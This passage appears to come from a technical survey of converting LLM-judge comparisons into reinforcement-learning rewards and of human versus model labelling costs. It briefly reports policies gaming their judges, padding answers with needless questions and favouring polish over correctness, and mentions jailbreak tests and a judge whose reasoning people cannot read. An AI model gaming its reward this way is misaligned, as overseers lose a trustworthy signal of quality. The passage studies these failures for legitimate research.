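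The judge's mistake in ranking D over A makes the fit finite, because the results now run in a circle from A to B to C to D and back to A. A and B have two wins each, and C and D have one each. When every response has been compared with every other, the fit depends only on the number of wins, so A ties with B and C ties with D, even though A beat B and C beat D. For the predicted wins to match the actual ones, A and B must each beat C and D with a probability of 0.75, which means a gap of ln 3, or 1.10 (191 Elo points). The advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. The one wrong verdict has more than doubled the push towards B and away from C, although neither was in that comparison.

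A simple way to make the fit converge is to give each response one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an opponent whose score is fixed at 0. On the tidy results, the scores then settle at 1.23, 0.38, −0.38 and −1.23, and the advantages are 1.35, 0.42, −0.42 and −1.35. These advantages are almost the same as those from win rates, which are much easier to compute. A Bradley–Terry fit is worth the trouble when responses have met different opponents, because it can account for some opponents being stronger than others.

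### Repeated knockouts

The number of pairs grows with the square of the group's size, while a knockout tournament needs one match fewer than there are responses. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, turn knockouts into rewards as follows:

1. Shuffle the responses and divide them into small groups, which in the simplest version are pairs.
2. Give the judge the prompt, a rubric and the responses in one group, and have it pick the winner.
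3. Give each winner one point and a place in the next round. Repeat from step 1 until one response is left.
4. Run the whole tournament M times with new shuffles and add up each response's points.
5. Subtract the lowest total in the group from each response's total, then divide by the difference between the highest and the lowest.

The result of a single knockout depends heavily on the draw. If A meets B in the first round, B is out with no points, and C gets a point for beating D. The second-best response then ties with the worst. Repeating the knockout with different draws reduces this effect. There are three ways to pair four responses, and if each occurs once, A gets 6 points, B 2, C 1 and D 0. The rewards are 1, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.

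| Conversion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks | 1.18 | 0.39 | 0 | −1.57 |
| Win rates over all pairs | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Elo ratings, K = 32 | 1.33 | 0.47 | −0.47 | −1.33 |
| Bradley–Terry fit with imaginary matches | 1.35 | 0.42 | −0.42 | −1.35 |
| Three knockouts | 1.65 | −0.11 | −0.55 | −0.99 |

The table shows the GRPO advantages when every verdict is right. Knockouts concentrate the reward on the winner, so training slightly discourages even B, which beats half the group. Whether that is good depends on how much the developer trusts the judge to rank the best responses correctly.

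Repeating the tournament does little to correct the judge's errors. Yang and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, so it should give nearly the same verdict whenever it compares the same two responses in the same order. If it wrongly prefers D to A, A loses and scores no points in every tournament that pairs them in the first round.

Zhang and colleagues seed the knockout, as in tennis, so that the ranking depends less on who meets whom. The policy first writes one response at a temperature of 0, always taking its most likely token. The judge compares every other response in the group with this one and scores both, which gives a provisional ranking. The knockout then pairs the highest seed with the lowest. In the example, A would meet D, B would meet C, and A and B would meet in the final. Responses eliminated in the same round are ranked by their average scores in earlier matches.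 The response ranked k-th out of N gets a reward of 1 − (k − 1)/(N − 1), so the rewards are evenly spaced, like the win rates in a strict order.

They tested five formats with eight responses per prompt. The last column shows how often the trained policy's travel plans beat reference plans from strong commercial models. Before reinforcement learning, the rate was 16.4%.

| Format | Matches | Win rate after training |
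|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the temperature-0 response only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system (responses with equal records meet) | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

The seeded knockout did about as well as comparing all pairs, and it used half as many matches. The two methods differed by up to six points in either direction on individual kinds of task, so the gap of 0.4 in the average is little evidence that either is better. Seeding seems to matter, since double elimination used as many matches as the seeded knockout and did worse.

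*Reward Reasoning Model* compared knockouts with Elo ratings for the simpler task of picking the best of eight solutions to maths problems. With its larger judge, the pick was correct 90.3% of the time using Elo ratings and 90.0% using an unseeded knockout. With a majority vote over eight judgements of each comparison, the figures were 90.5% and 90.4%. A knockout needs fewer comparisons and is almost as accurate for finding a single winner. But training with GRPO also uses the order of the other seven responses, which a knockout measures poorly.

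### Counting the judge's work

Song and colleagues give the quadratic cost of all-pairs comparison as a reason to train judges that mark one response at a time. For a group of eight, the number of judge calls looks like this:

| Conversion | Judge calls |
|---|---|
| One mark per response | 8 |
| Comparison with one response from outside the group | 8 |
| One knockout | 7 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 |
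| Four knockouts | 28 |
| All pairs | 28 |
| All pairs, each in both orders | 56 |

A group of 16 responses has 120 pairs, but a knockout needs only 15 matches. Comparing each pair in both orders, to correct for position bias, doubles the number of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues do this throughout and add up the two sets of scores, so their seeded knockout takes 28 calls rather than 14. Yang and colleagues shuffle the responses instead, which adds no comparisons but corrects the bias only on average.

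Training time depends on more than the number of judge calls. A comparison contains two responses, so the judge reads more than when it marks one. All-pairs matches can run at once, but a knockout among eight responses has three rounds that must run in sequence. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, one pass over the data took 11 hours on average with marks, 60 hours with one knockout per group, 73 hours with four, and 89 hours with all pairs. Each extra knockout added only three to five hours, so most of the difference between marks and knockouts must come from something other than the number of calls, perhaps from waiting for the slowest response in each group or from policies that write longer answers.

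### Do comparisons train better policies?

Yang and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of these reward designs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer open-ended research questions using a search engine and a web browser. Before training began, GPT-4o wrote a rubric of five to seven criteria for each question. The policy wrote eight responses per question, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged them. The methods differed only in how they turned the judge's feedback into rewards.

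A response also earned 1 for following the required format. Step 5 of the tournament keeps the tournament reward between 0 and 1 in every group, so a tournament winner with a broken format gets the same total as the weakest response with a correct format.

The test was Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research reports, on which the untrained policy scored 32.13. After two passes over the training data, ordinary GRPO scored 32.14 when the judge gave a single mark and 41.20 when it marked each criterion separately. Win rates over all pairs reached 50.57. The best baseline was GDPO, the method that normalises each reward component before combining them, at 50.71. The tournaments produced these scores:

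| Repeats | Pairs, one winner | Groups of four, two winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.20 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 52.96 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 47.81 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 55.04 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 53.84 | 55.09 |

The best tournament setting scored 55.09, 4.38 points above GDPO. (The 4.52-point lead in the paper's abstract is over the all-pairs baseline.) But this compares the best of ten tournament settings with a single version of each baseline. The ten settings average 51.8, about one point above GDPO, and only six beat it.

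The results across repeats are also uneven. More repeats should make the ranking more accurate, but in groups of four, a third repeat lowered the score by more than seven points, and eight repeats gave the best result of all. With pairs, three repeats scored best after the first pass, at 52.28, and worst after the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that different formats suit different stages of training. But each score comes from a single training run, so chance is at least as good an explanation. If chance caused these swings, it could also account for a four-point lead.

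Another weakness is that the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, both supplied the rewards and did the evaluation. Yang and colleagues had Qwen3-30B re-evaluate the policies from the end of the first pass. The tournament policies scored between 38.6 and 43.1, compared with 35.5 for all pairs and 33.5 for GDPO, so it is unlikely that the policies had merely adapted to one judge. But both judges are Qwen models and may favour responses that people wouldn't. On HealthBench-Professional, a set of medical tasks, the tournament policies scored between 51.1 and 52.5, all pairs 51.7 and the best method based on marks 50.6. These differences are too small to clearly favour tournaments.

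The experiment shows that comparisons can work far better than marks fed straight into GRPO. After two passes, every tournament setting beat both versions of GRPO by a wide margin. But GDPO, which also used marks, matched the all-pairs tournament. The marks evidently contained much of the same information, which GRPO lost by adding up the criteria before normalising them. A developer who already has a rubric could first try normalising each criterion before adding them up, which needs no comparisons.

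Zhang and colleagues report a larger advantage. With 16 responses per prompt, their seeded knockout raised the win rate on travel planning to 41.8%, while GRPO with marks stayed at 16.4%, the policy's starting rate. However, the judge in the knockouts received the policy's reasoning and its use of search tools as well as the final answer, while the judge that gave marks received only the answer. The knockout's win rate also rose with group size, from 20.8% with two responses to 32.5% with eight. One of the two models that evaluated the plans was also the training judge, though the evaluators' verdicts agreed with people's 73.9% of the time.

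### The group average never moves

Every match produces exactly one win, so the average win rate in a group is always 0.5. The average Elo rating is also fixed. The winner gains as many points as the loser loses, and *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) notes that the sum of all the ratings therefore stays constant. If every response starts at 1,000, the group's average stays at 1,000 throughout training.

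Developers normally watch the average reward to see whether training works. With relative rewards, the average stays flat however much the policy improves or worsens, because the responses being compared improve or worsen together. Yang and colleagues therefore use the training reward only to check that the program computes it correctly, and measure progress on separate tests.

The top-ranked response in a group gets a positive advantage even if every response is poor. Suppose all four responses wrongly claim that summer is warmer because the Earth is closer to the Sun. The best written one wins all three of its matches and gets an advantage of 1.34, the same as a clear and correct explanation would get for ranking first in a better group. Similarly, the lowest-ranked of four excellent responses gets −1.34.

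GRPO does something similar with ordinary marks, since it subtracts the group's mean, but the original marks still show how good the group was. If all four responses got 2 out of 10, the low marks would appear in the training log, the advantages would all be 0, and the program could discard the group or draw new responses. Win rates alone provide no basis for doing so. Letting the judge declare ties helps when the responses are equally bad, but not when one false explanation is better written than the others.

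Zhang and Ranganath (2025) offer a theoretical argument for training on win rates. They prove that any evaluation of a generative model that respects both the preferences in the data and how common each response is in the data must be some form of win rate. But a win rate always depends on the opponent. When responses are compared within a group sampled from the policy, the opponent is the policy itself, so the standard changes as the policy gets better or worse.

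### Comparison with an anchor

A fixed opponent solves part of this problem. The developer chooses one response to the prompt as an *anchor*, and the judge compares every new response with it throughout training. The average reward can then rise as the policy improves. If all four responses give the Earth's distance from the Sun as the cause and the anchor is correct, all four lose and none gets a positive advantage. This works only if the anchor comes from outside the policy. The temperature-0 response that Zhang and colleagues use for seeding comes from the current policy, so it changes along with the others.

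Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes anchors at a large scale. Beam has 501 billion parameters, and part of its training was meant to make it more helpful in open-ended conversations. The procedure had these steps:

1. Before training, several models write candidate anchors for each prompt. The program goes through them in a fixed order of priority and keeps the first that is accurate and up to date. If none is, it drops the prompt, which happened in 2.6% of cases.
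2. During training, the judge compares the policy's final answer with the anchor, using a rubric of nine qualities such as correctness, focus and tone.
3. The judge returns one of five verdicts, from "strongly disfavored" to "strongly favored", and the program maps it to a number between 0 and 1.
4. The program subtracts a penalty that grows with the answer's length, because the judge preferred longer responses.

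Reflection tried two alternatives to the five verdicts. Scoring each response on its own squeezed each group into about a quarter of the reward range, much as Zhang and colleagues had found. Using the judge's preference logits, the raw numbers behind its choice between two responses, gave almost the maximum reward to responses that were barely better than the anchor, or no better at all. This may be because a judge's probabilities tend to go to extremes once it has settled on a choice. Five coarse verdicts avoid both problems because the judge has to state how large the difference is. Reflection gives no figures for this comparison.

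The program also cancels position bias without any extra calls. For each prompt, it decides once whether the anchor comes first or second, and keeps that order for every response in the group. Suppose the judge favours whatever comes first, and this lowers every verdict by one level when the anchor is first. GRPO removes this shared drop when it subtracts the group's mean. The cancellation isn't perfect at the ends of the scale. For example, a response at the lowest level can't drop any further, so a slightly better response can drop into a tie with it.

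A weak anchor, like a reference response that the policy always beats, gives most responses the top reward and leaves GRPO few differences to learn from. Reflection found that when anchors were too easy, rewards were already near the maximum at the start of training. Anchors from mid-sized models worked at first, but the policy had surpassed them by the end. An anchor that is too strong would put every response at the bottom of the scale. Developers therefore have to match anchors to the policy and may need to replace them as it improves, but reward curves from before and after a replacement are not comparable.

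Even a suitable anchor separates the responses less well than direct comparisons do. When A and B both beat the anchor by a similar amount, the results don't show which of the two is better. This probably explains why comparison with a single response came last among Zhang and colleagues' five formats. A developer can combine the two approaches by adding a fixed response to an all-pairs comparison. With four other responses, the average win rate of those four is 0.375 if they all lose to the fixed response and 0.625 if they all beat it, so the curve can show progress again.

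An anchor doesn't protect against a policy that learns to fool the judge, because the average reward rises in that case too. Under Reflection's first recipe for Beam, the model improved early on and then collapsed as the policy exploited the judge's weaknesses. A second recipe used a stronger judge and stronger anchors, but the model stopped improving early. The final recipe added remedies for specific tricks. For example, the policy had started asking needless follow-up questions, partly because other training tasks required it to ask the user for information. Two extra graders lowered the reward, one for padding such as these questions and the other for holding back an answer. Under this recipe, the model kept improving until the end of training.

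Reflection could see the difference between the three recipes because it measured quality separately from the reward. It had another judge compare each version of the model with six other models on 455 prompts, and converted the results to Elo ratings with a Bradley–Terry fit. Human annotators also rated new responses every two weeks, and Reflection used their ratings to readjust both judges. Beam finished with an Elo rating of about 1,044, compared with 1,000 for the rival model GLM-5.2. From the Elo ratings, Reflection predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%.

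## What human and automated feedback cost

While training Beam, Reflection had a judge model evaluate every response but had people rate new ones only every two weeks. Cost explains much of this division of labour, but "the cost of feedback" can mean any of three things:

- Labelling a dataset: the developer pays once for each comparison that a reward model learns from.
- Scoring a run: the developer pays for every response the policy writes during training.
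- Building and running the scorer: the developer trains a reward model or tests a judge's prompt, then pays for the GPUs that run it.

Claims that model feedback is ten or a hundred times cheaper than human feedback usually concern labelling.

### The price of one label

Lee and colleagues show their working in most detail, using prices from September 2023. Google Cloud then charged an average of about $0.11 for a person to classify 50 words of text. A Reddit post and two candidate summaries had 304 words on average, so one comparison cost

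304 / 50 × $0.11 = $0.67

For the model's price they took GPT-4, which cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. The prompt had 830 tokens and the model's reasoning 61, and the program asked about each pair twice, once in each order:

2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

They round this to $0.06, which makes the human label about eleven times as expensive. This slightly understates the model's cost, because in their procedure the model reads the prompt twice, once to write its reasoning and again to choose. Paying for both readings would bring the label to about $0.11. Their experiments also used PaLM 2 rather than the model priced here.

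Model prices have fallen steeply since then. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) lists GPT-4o at $0.0025 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.01 per 1,000 written. At those prices the same label costs $0.0054, and the human label costs about 125 times as much. In *Lecture 7* (2026), Lambert similarly estimates that a human preference costs $1 to more than $10 and a model's less than $0.01. Lambert expects the gap to widen because human labour costs stay roughly flat while models keep getting cheaper.

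*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports an even larger gap, in yuan. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled all nine responses to a prompt for ¥0.32, while human labels cost ¥6.3 per pair, with three annotators judging each pair. The paper puts the human cost per prompt at about ¥150, or 470 times the model's, but nine responses form 36 pairs, which at ¥6.3 each cost ¥227, or about 700 times the model's. Both ratios assume that annotators judge every pair separately. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators ranked up to nine responses at once, and ranking nine gives the same 36 comparisons with much less reading.

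Short texts are cheaper to label, whether people or models do the labeling. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) collected labels for whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Half of the comments had 14 words or fewer. Human labels cost $0.083 per comment, and GPT-5.2 labels cost $0.001. These labels classify comments rather than compare responses, but the ratio between human and model costs is similar to the one for summaries.

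### The bill for one training run

Consider a run of 1,000 steps in which the policy writes eight responses to each of 128 prompts at every step. The run needs

1,000 × 128 × 8 = 1,024,000 scores

If a judge compares all the pairs in each group of eight instead, it makes 28 comparisons per group, or 3,584,000 in total.

A reward model is the cheapest scorer in the table below apart from plain code. Huang, Fan and colleagues scored 1,530 examples in three minutes on one A100 GPU. They priced that time at one-eighth of Amazon's hourly rate of $32.77 for a machine with eight such GPUs, which comes to $0.000134 per example.

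| Scorer | Unit price | One score per response | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 2026, upper figure | $10 | $10.2 million | $35.8 million |
| Person, 2026, lower figure | $1 | $1.02 million | $3.58 million |
| Person, 2023 | $0.67 | $686,000 | $2.40 million |
| GPT-4, 2023 | $0.06 | $61,400 | $215,000 |
| Model, 2026, upper limit | $0.01 | $10,200 | $35,800 |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | $0.0054 | $5,500 | $19,400 |
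| Reward model, 2024 | $0.000134 | $137 | not needed |

The label prices are for reading two responses, so they somewhat overstate the cost of scoring one. A model that scores one response at a time also doesn't need a second run with the order reversed, which would roughly halve the two GPT figures in the third column.

Paying people to score this run would be impractical, as much because of the delay as the money. If 100 annotators each judged one response a minute, each step would take them about ten minutes. The run would take 171 hours, or 21 working days, and the GPUs would be idle for most of it.

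The alternative is to have people label a dataset once. Lee and colleagues used 92,000 human comparisons of summaries, which would cost about $62,000 at $0.67 each. A reward model trained on them could then score the whole run for $137, and a second run for another $137.

Christiano and colleagues showed in 2017 that agents can learn from a small amount of human feedback. People took between 35 minutes and an hour to give the 700 answers used to train the simulated robots. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments, and the learned reward covered the rest. Giving feedback on text takes longer. At 240 words a minute, reading one post and two summaries takes about 75 seconds, not including the time to decide which summary is better.

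Labelling once also saves money when the labeller is a model. GPT-4o could label the 92,000 pairs for about $500, and the reward model's scores would bring the total to about $630, compared with $5,500 for having GPT-4o score every response directly. As Lee and colleagues point out, a developer can then afford a larger labeller, since it runs only once. The resulting policy may be worse, though, because theirs did better when the labeller scored responses directly than when a reward model learned from its labels.

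### What unit prices leave out

The first version of the instructions for annotators often fails. Hakimi and colleagues first asked one broad question about each comment, and their annotators barely agreed, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.175 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). They then split the question in two, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays immigrants negatively. They also tested eight annotators on 50 comments and kept six. Agreement in the main round was still only 0.43 on a similar scale.

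The usual remedy for disagreement is to pay several annotators to compare the same pair of responses. If each annotator picks the better response 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 84% of the time. The label then costs three times as much, which is one reason Li and colleagues' price per pair is high.

Difficult material takes far longer to judge than a Reddit post. For *MM-RLHF* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), more than 50 annotators and eight experts spent two months comparing responses to questions about images and videos. Image questions that called for long answers took over eight minutes each on average. At that rate, every $10 of hourly pay adds $1.33 to the cost of a question, and the 9,575 questions of this type would take nearly 1,300 hours. Annotators ranked all the responses to a question, so each question yields several comparisons,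 but with specialists the price can easily reach several dollars per judgement.

Buying comparisons from an outside company adds delay and waste. Lambert calls a contract of about $500,000 small. At $1 to $10 each, it would buy 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. They arrive in weekly batches over six weeks, and developers should expect to discard more of the early batches, when both sides are still working out what they want. If a quarter of the data is unusable, each usable comparison effectively costs a third more. Developers also have to book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, whether or not the policy will be ready. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

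Comparisons are most useful when the responses come from the current policy or a closely related one. As training changes the policy, the reward model becomes outdated, and the developer may need new comparisons. Lambert cites the 14 stages of data collection for Llama 2. The $62,000 in the example is therefore the price of one round. A judge model can score new responses without new labels, but the developer still has to check that its verdicts remain sound.

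The $137 estimate for the reward model is also too low in practice, because it assumes the GPU is never idle. At the measured speed, scoring the run takes about 33 GPU-hours. But if the reward model occupies four GPUs throughout a two-day run, the developer pays for 192 GPU-hours, or $786. Large models need several GPUs just to fit in memory. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and each of the A100s that Huang, Fan and colleagues used holds 80 gigabytes. They trained their smaller reward models on eight of these GPUs and the 70-billion-parameter one on 32.

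A judge model's largest hidden cost is the text it writes. The cost of $0.0054 per label assumes only 61 tokens of reasoning. At the same prices, a call that reads an 830-token prompt once and writes 61 tokens costs $0.0027. If the judge writes 4,096 tokens, the limit in Ding's example for verl, the call costs $0.043, and 1,024,000 scores cost $44,000 instead of $2,700.

### Using fewer human labels

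Some tasks have reference answers, which can replace human comparisons. Li and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-Turbo was a poor judge of multiple-choice and maths questions because it preferred detailed, well-presented responses even when they were wrong. They changed the procedure for these questions:

1. The model extracts each response's final answer and checks it against the reference answer.
2. Every response with a correct answer beats every response with a wrong one.
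3. The model compares the reasoning of the correct responses with one another. Wrong responses count as tied, and the reward model learns nothing from those pairs.

This raised label accuracy from 48% to 82% on multiple-choice questions and from 56% to 80% on maths. The price per prompt rose only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35, excluding the cost of writing reference answers where none exist.

Huang, Fan and colleagues train a reward model on 15% of the human comparisons, then use it to label more pairs. The model scores the unlabelled pairs, and they keep those where it is confident, for example when it gives one response a probability above 0.55 of being good and the other below 0.45. The model then trains on these pairs and repeats the process, moving on to pairs of more similar quality. The table shows the results on Anthropic's helpful-dialogue data, where accuracy means agreement with human choices.

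| Labels before self-training | Cost per comparison | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People label everything, no self-training | $0.668 | 70.45% |
| People label 60% | $0.402 | 71.83% |
| People label 15% | $0.100 | 68.56% |
| GPT-4o labels 15% | $0.002 | 67.64% |

Having people label 15% of the data instead of all of it cuts the cost by 85% and lowers accuracy by about two points. Replacing those people with GPT-4o removes nearly all the remaining cost and lowers accuracy by one more point, even though the test favours human labels by using human choices as the standard. Having people label 60% of the data beat full human labelling by 1.4 points. The confident labels may have been less noisy than the human ones they replaced, but a difference that small could also be chance.

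The natural next step is to give people only the cases that models find difficult. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert reports that work from 2025 found this to be the best mixture on broad evaluations: most comparisons go to models and the hard ones to people. No study has mapped the right balance across all domains. Two results suggest that the choice of cases matters and is hard to get right:

- Lee and colleagues trained a reward model on human and model labels together, without sending particular cases to either. The resulting policy beat the starting policy in 71% of comparisons, against 74% with human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant.
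- Hakimi and colleagues tested four ways of choosing the most informative comments to label. None reliably beat choosing at random. Their pool was already narrow, because a model had removed every comment unrelated to immigration, so there may have been few easy cases left to skip.

### Making a judge's reasoning cheaper

Many judgements don't need 4,096 tokens of reasoning. *Reason Only When Needed* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the model answer five times without reasoning. If at least four answers agree, the program accepts that answer. Otherwise the model writes several chains of reasoning, and a small scoring network picks the best. On a benchmark of maths problems, the model skipped the reasoning in 58% of cases.

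Xue and colleagues claim that this cut computation by 49% and waiting time by 62%, but their detailed results show savings of about a third in each. Compared with always reasoning, computation fell from 23.4 to 15.7 trillion operations and time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds, while accuracy rose from 75.2% to 78.4%. The 49% figure may have been calculated in the wrong direction, since going from 15.7 to 23.4 is an increase of 49%.

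*Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge model that reasons without writing its reasoning in words. An ordinary judge chooses one token at each step and uses it as input to the next. This judge instead uses a weighted blend of many tokens' embeddings, and each blend replaces about nine tokens of written evaluation. On one set of chat comparisons, it needed 74 steps on average instead of 660. Over four test sets, with five votes per comparison, judging took between a seventh and a sixth of the time. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 69.0%, compared with 68.1% for a judge that trained on the same data and wrote its reasoning out.

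The drawback is that people cannot read the blends. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model to turn them back into text, and it recovered nearly all the verdicts on individual criteria. But they tested it on blends made by compressing written evaluations, so the result is weaker evidence about blends the judge produces by itself. Both papers' accuracy figures come from benchmarks, and Raychev and colleagues found that benchmark results poorly predict how well a judge trains a policy.

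### Whether the cheaper labels are good enough

Lee and colleagues found little reason to pay human labelers for summaries and everyday dialogue. Policies trained on human and model labels did about equally well on summaries, and those trained on model labels did better on harmlessness. On helpful dialogue, the policy trained on human labels beat the starting policy in 64% of comparisons, and the one trained on model labels did so in 63%.

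It is less clear how much the developer should spend on the labelling model. The largest version of PaLM 2 agreed with human choices on summaries 78.0% of the time, the middle one 73.8% and the smallest 62.7%. Yet the policy trained on the smallest model's labels beat the starting policy 68% of the time, against 71% with the largest, which was not a significant difference. In another test, a better prompt raised the large model's agreement by only 1.9 points, but people preferred the resulting policy in 59% of direct comparisons. These results are hard to reconcile, and each comes from only one pair of policies. A developer could label a few thousand pairs with a cheap model first, since an expensive one may add little.

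Li and colleagues' first experiment shows most clearly how cheap labels can do damage. Training on GPT-3.5-Turbo's plain comparisons led people to prefer the policy's responses more often than before, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.6 percentage points. The responses had become more attractive and less often correct. With the reference-answer procedure and some extra safety data, the share rose by 2.1 points instead. GPT-3.5-Turbo is an old model, and Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* dates reliable judging to the GPT-4 generation that followed. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on school maths, but the same failure could still occur on any task where presentation is easier to judge than correctness.

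Price alone can't decide between human and model labels, because their errors differ. Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Collecting more labels reduces noise but not bias, so asking three people helps more than asking the same model three times. The rule understates human bias, since people's shared preference for longer summaries also lengthened the policy's output in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

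Several researchers argue, for different reasons, that human data is still necessary. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4o was much worse than human experts at comparing responses about images, where a small visual detail can determine which response is better. Lee and colleagues would keep trained experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment, where a model's biases could do serious harm. Lambert observes that the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, although in academic studies model preferences work about as well. The laboratories don't publish the comparison, so outsiders can't tell whether the advantage comes from the human judgements or the accompanying prompts.

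Mercor, which sells human data, says that synthetic data alone is generally thought unable to take a model past the current frontier, because the new model inherits the errors of the one that produced the data. This seems too strong for feedback, as opposed to text that the policy copies, because judging a response is often easier than writing it. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge was exactly the same model as the policy at the start of training, and people preferred the trained policy's responses to the original's 66% of the time.

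Human labels are easiest to justify for evaluation. Hakimi and colleagues' classifiers did better when trained on GPT-5.2's labels for about 25,000 comments than on people's labels for 3,800, at roughly a tenth of the cost. But showing this required testing both on comments that people had labelled. Such tests cost little compared with training data. Distinguishing a judge that is right 60% of the time from random guessing takes 190 expert comparisons, which would cost $1,900 even at $10 each.

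## When a single score misleads training

A single score can mislead training even when the labels behind it are careful. People's preferences may not fit on one scale, or the policy may find responses that the reward model overrates, even though the model did well on a benchmark.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose three annotators read three correct explanations of summer. E is the shortest, F has the best everyday comparison, and G suggests an experiment with a lamp and a ball. The first annotator ranks them E, F, G from best to worst, the second F, G, E, and the third G, E, F.

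Annotators can each rank responses E, F and G consistently and still produce majorities that no set of scores can reproduce. Suppose two out of three annotators prefer E to F, two out of three prefer F to G, and two out of three prefer G to E. The first two majorities require scores with r_E > r_F and r_F > r_G, so r_E > r_G, but the third requires r_G > r_E.

As with the earlier circle of A, B and C, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that could predict each pair separately.

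An incomplete dataset can mislead training more than equal scores, which at least favour nobody. If annotators compare only E with F and F with G, the model fits their votes perfectly but predicts that E beats G four times in five, when the true figure is one in three. The loss does not reveal this mistake.

Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, argues that human feedback satisfies essentially none of the conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. People's preferences drift during labelling, depend on the framing of the question, and can be cyclic when the choice is complex, so that someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert doesn't estimate how common such cycles are. Disagreement between groups of annotators is easier to find than these cycles.

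### Two groups merged into one score

Suppose 60 parents and 40 astronomy students compare three of the original responses: the plain A, the technical B and the rambling C. The parents rank them A, B, C. The students want detail and rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each response wins.

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
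| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A wins a majority against each of the other two responses. But a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes gives B the highest score, 0.62, compared with 0.31 for A and −0.93 for C. Nobody ranks C first, yet dropping it from the data reverses the order of A and B, putting A ahead by 0.41.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives. This average is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives each candidate points according to its place on each ballot. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give any response any score.

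As in the fit to one group's matches above, each response's predicted wins must equal its actual wins, leaving aside a small penalty on large scores:

Σ_b σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ_b P(a beats b)

The sums run over all responses b, and each response counts as winning half the time against itself. The left side rises with r_a, so the response with more wins must have the higher score.

Annotators can exploit this rule. If the parents falsely rank C above B, B's average falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, which leaves A with the highest average, 60%.

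The rule also ignores how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot trained on feedback from mostly high-income users, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% who need it and −1 point to everyone else, because it wastes their time. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out. The paper proves that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. However, ignoring intensity also stops a small group with extreme preferences from dominating.

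### Scores that show disagreement

The same problem arises when a developer merges data collected under two sets of instructions. In Anthropic's public dialogue data, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, but the input to a reward model trained on all of it doesn't include which criterion the annotator used. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a language model into giving a harmful response.

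Their remedy replaces the score with a distribution of possible scores. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and uses the loss

loss = −log Φ((μ_chosen − μ_rejected) / √(s_chosen² + s_rejected²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, in the last two rows of the table, predicts probabilities for a set of evenly spaced scores. The developer can then rank responses by a cautious score, such as the value that a response has only a 1% chance of falling below.

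| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, without caution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score roughly halves the ordinary model's failures on jailbreaks but lowers helpfulness accuracy by two points. It works because a helpful but harmful response has a wide distribution. The fourth row shows that the distribution alone doesn't help. These figures measure which responses the reward models score higher, not how a policy trained with those models behaves. The cautious score would also penalize the Pell Grant information, whose value differs between groups for a good reason.

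### Training on comparisons instead of fixed scores

A developer can also keep the comparison and do without a fixed score. In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed *Nash learning from human feedback*, which treats training as a game between two policies. A preference model predicts which of two responses people would choose, and training looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent:

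maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

For the circle of E, F and G, the solution is a policy that writes each a third of the time. This policy wins half its comparisons against any opponent, while a policy that always writes E loses two thirds of its comparisons against one that always writes G.

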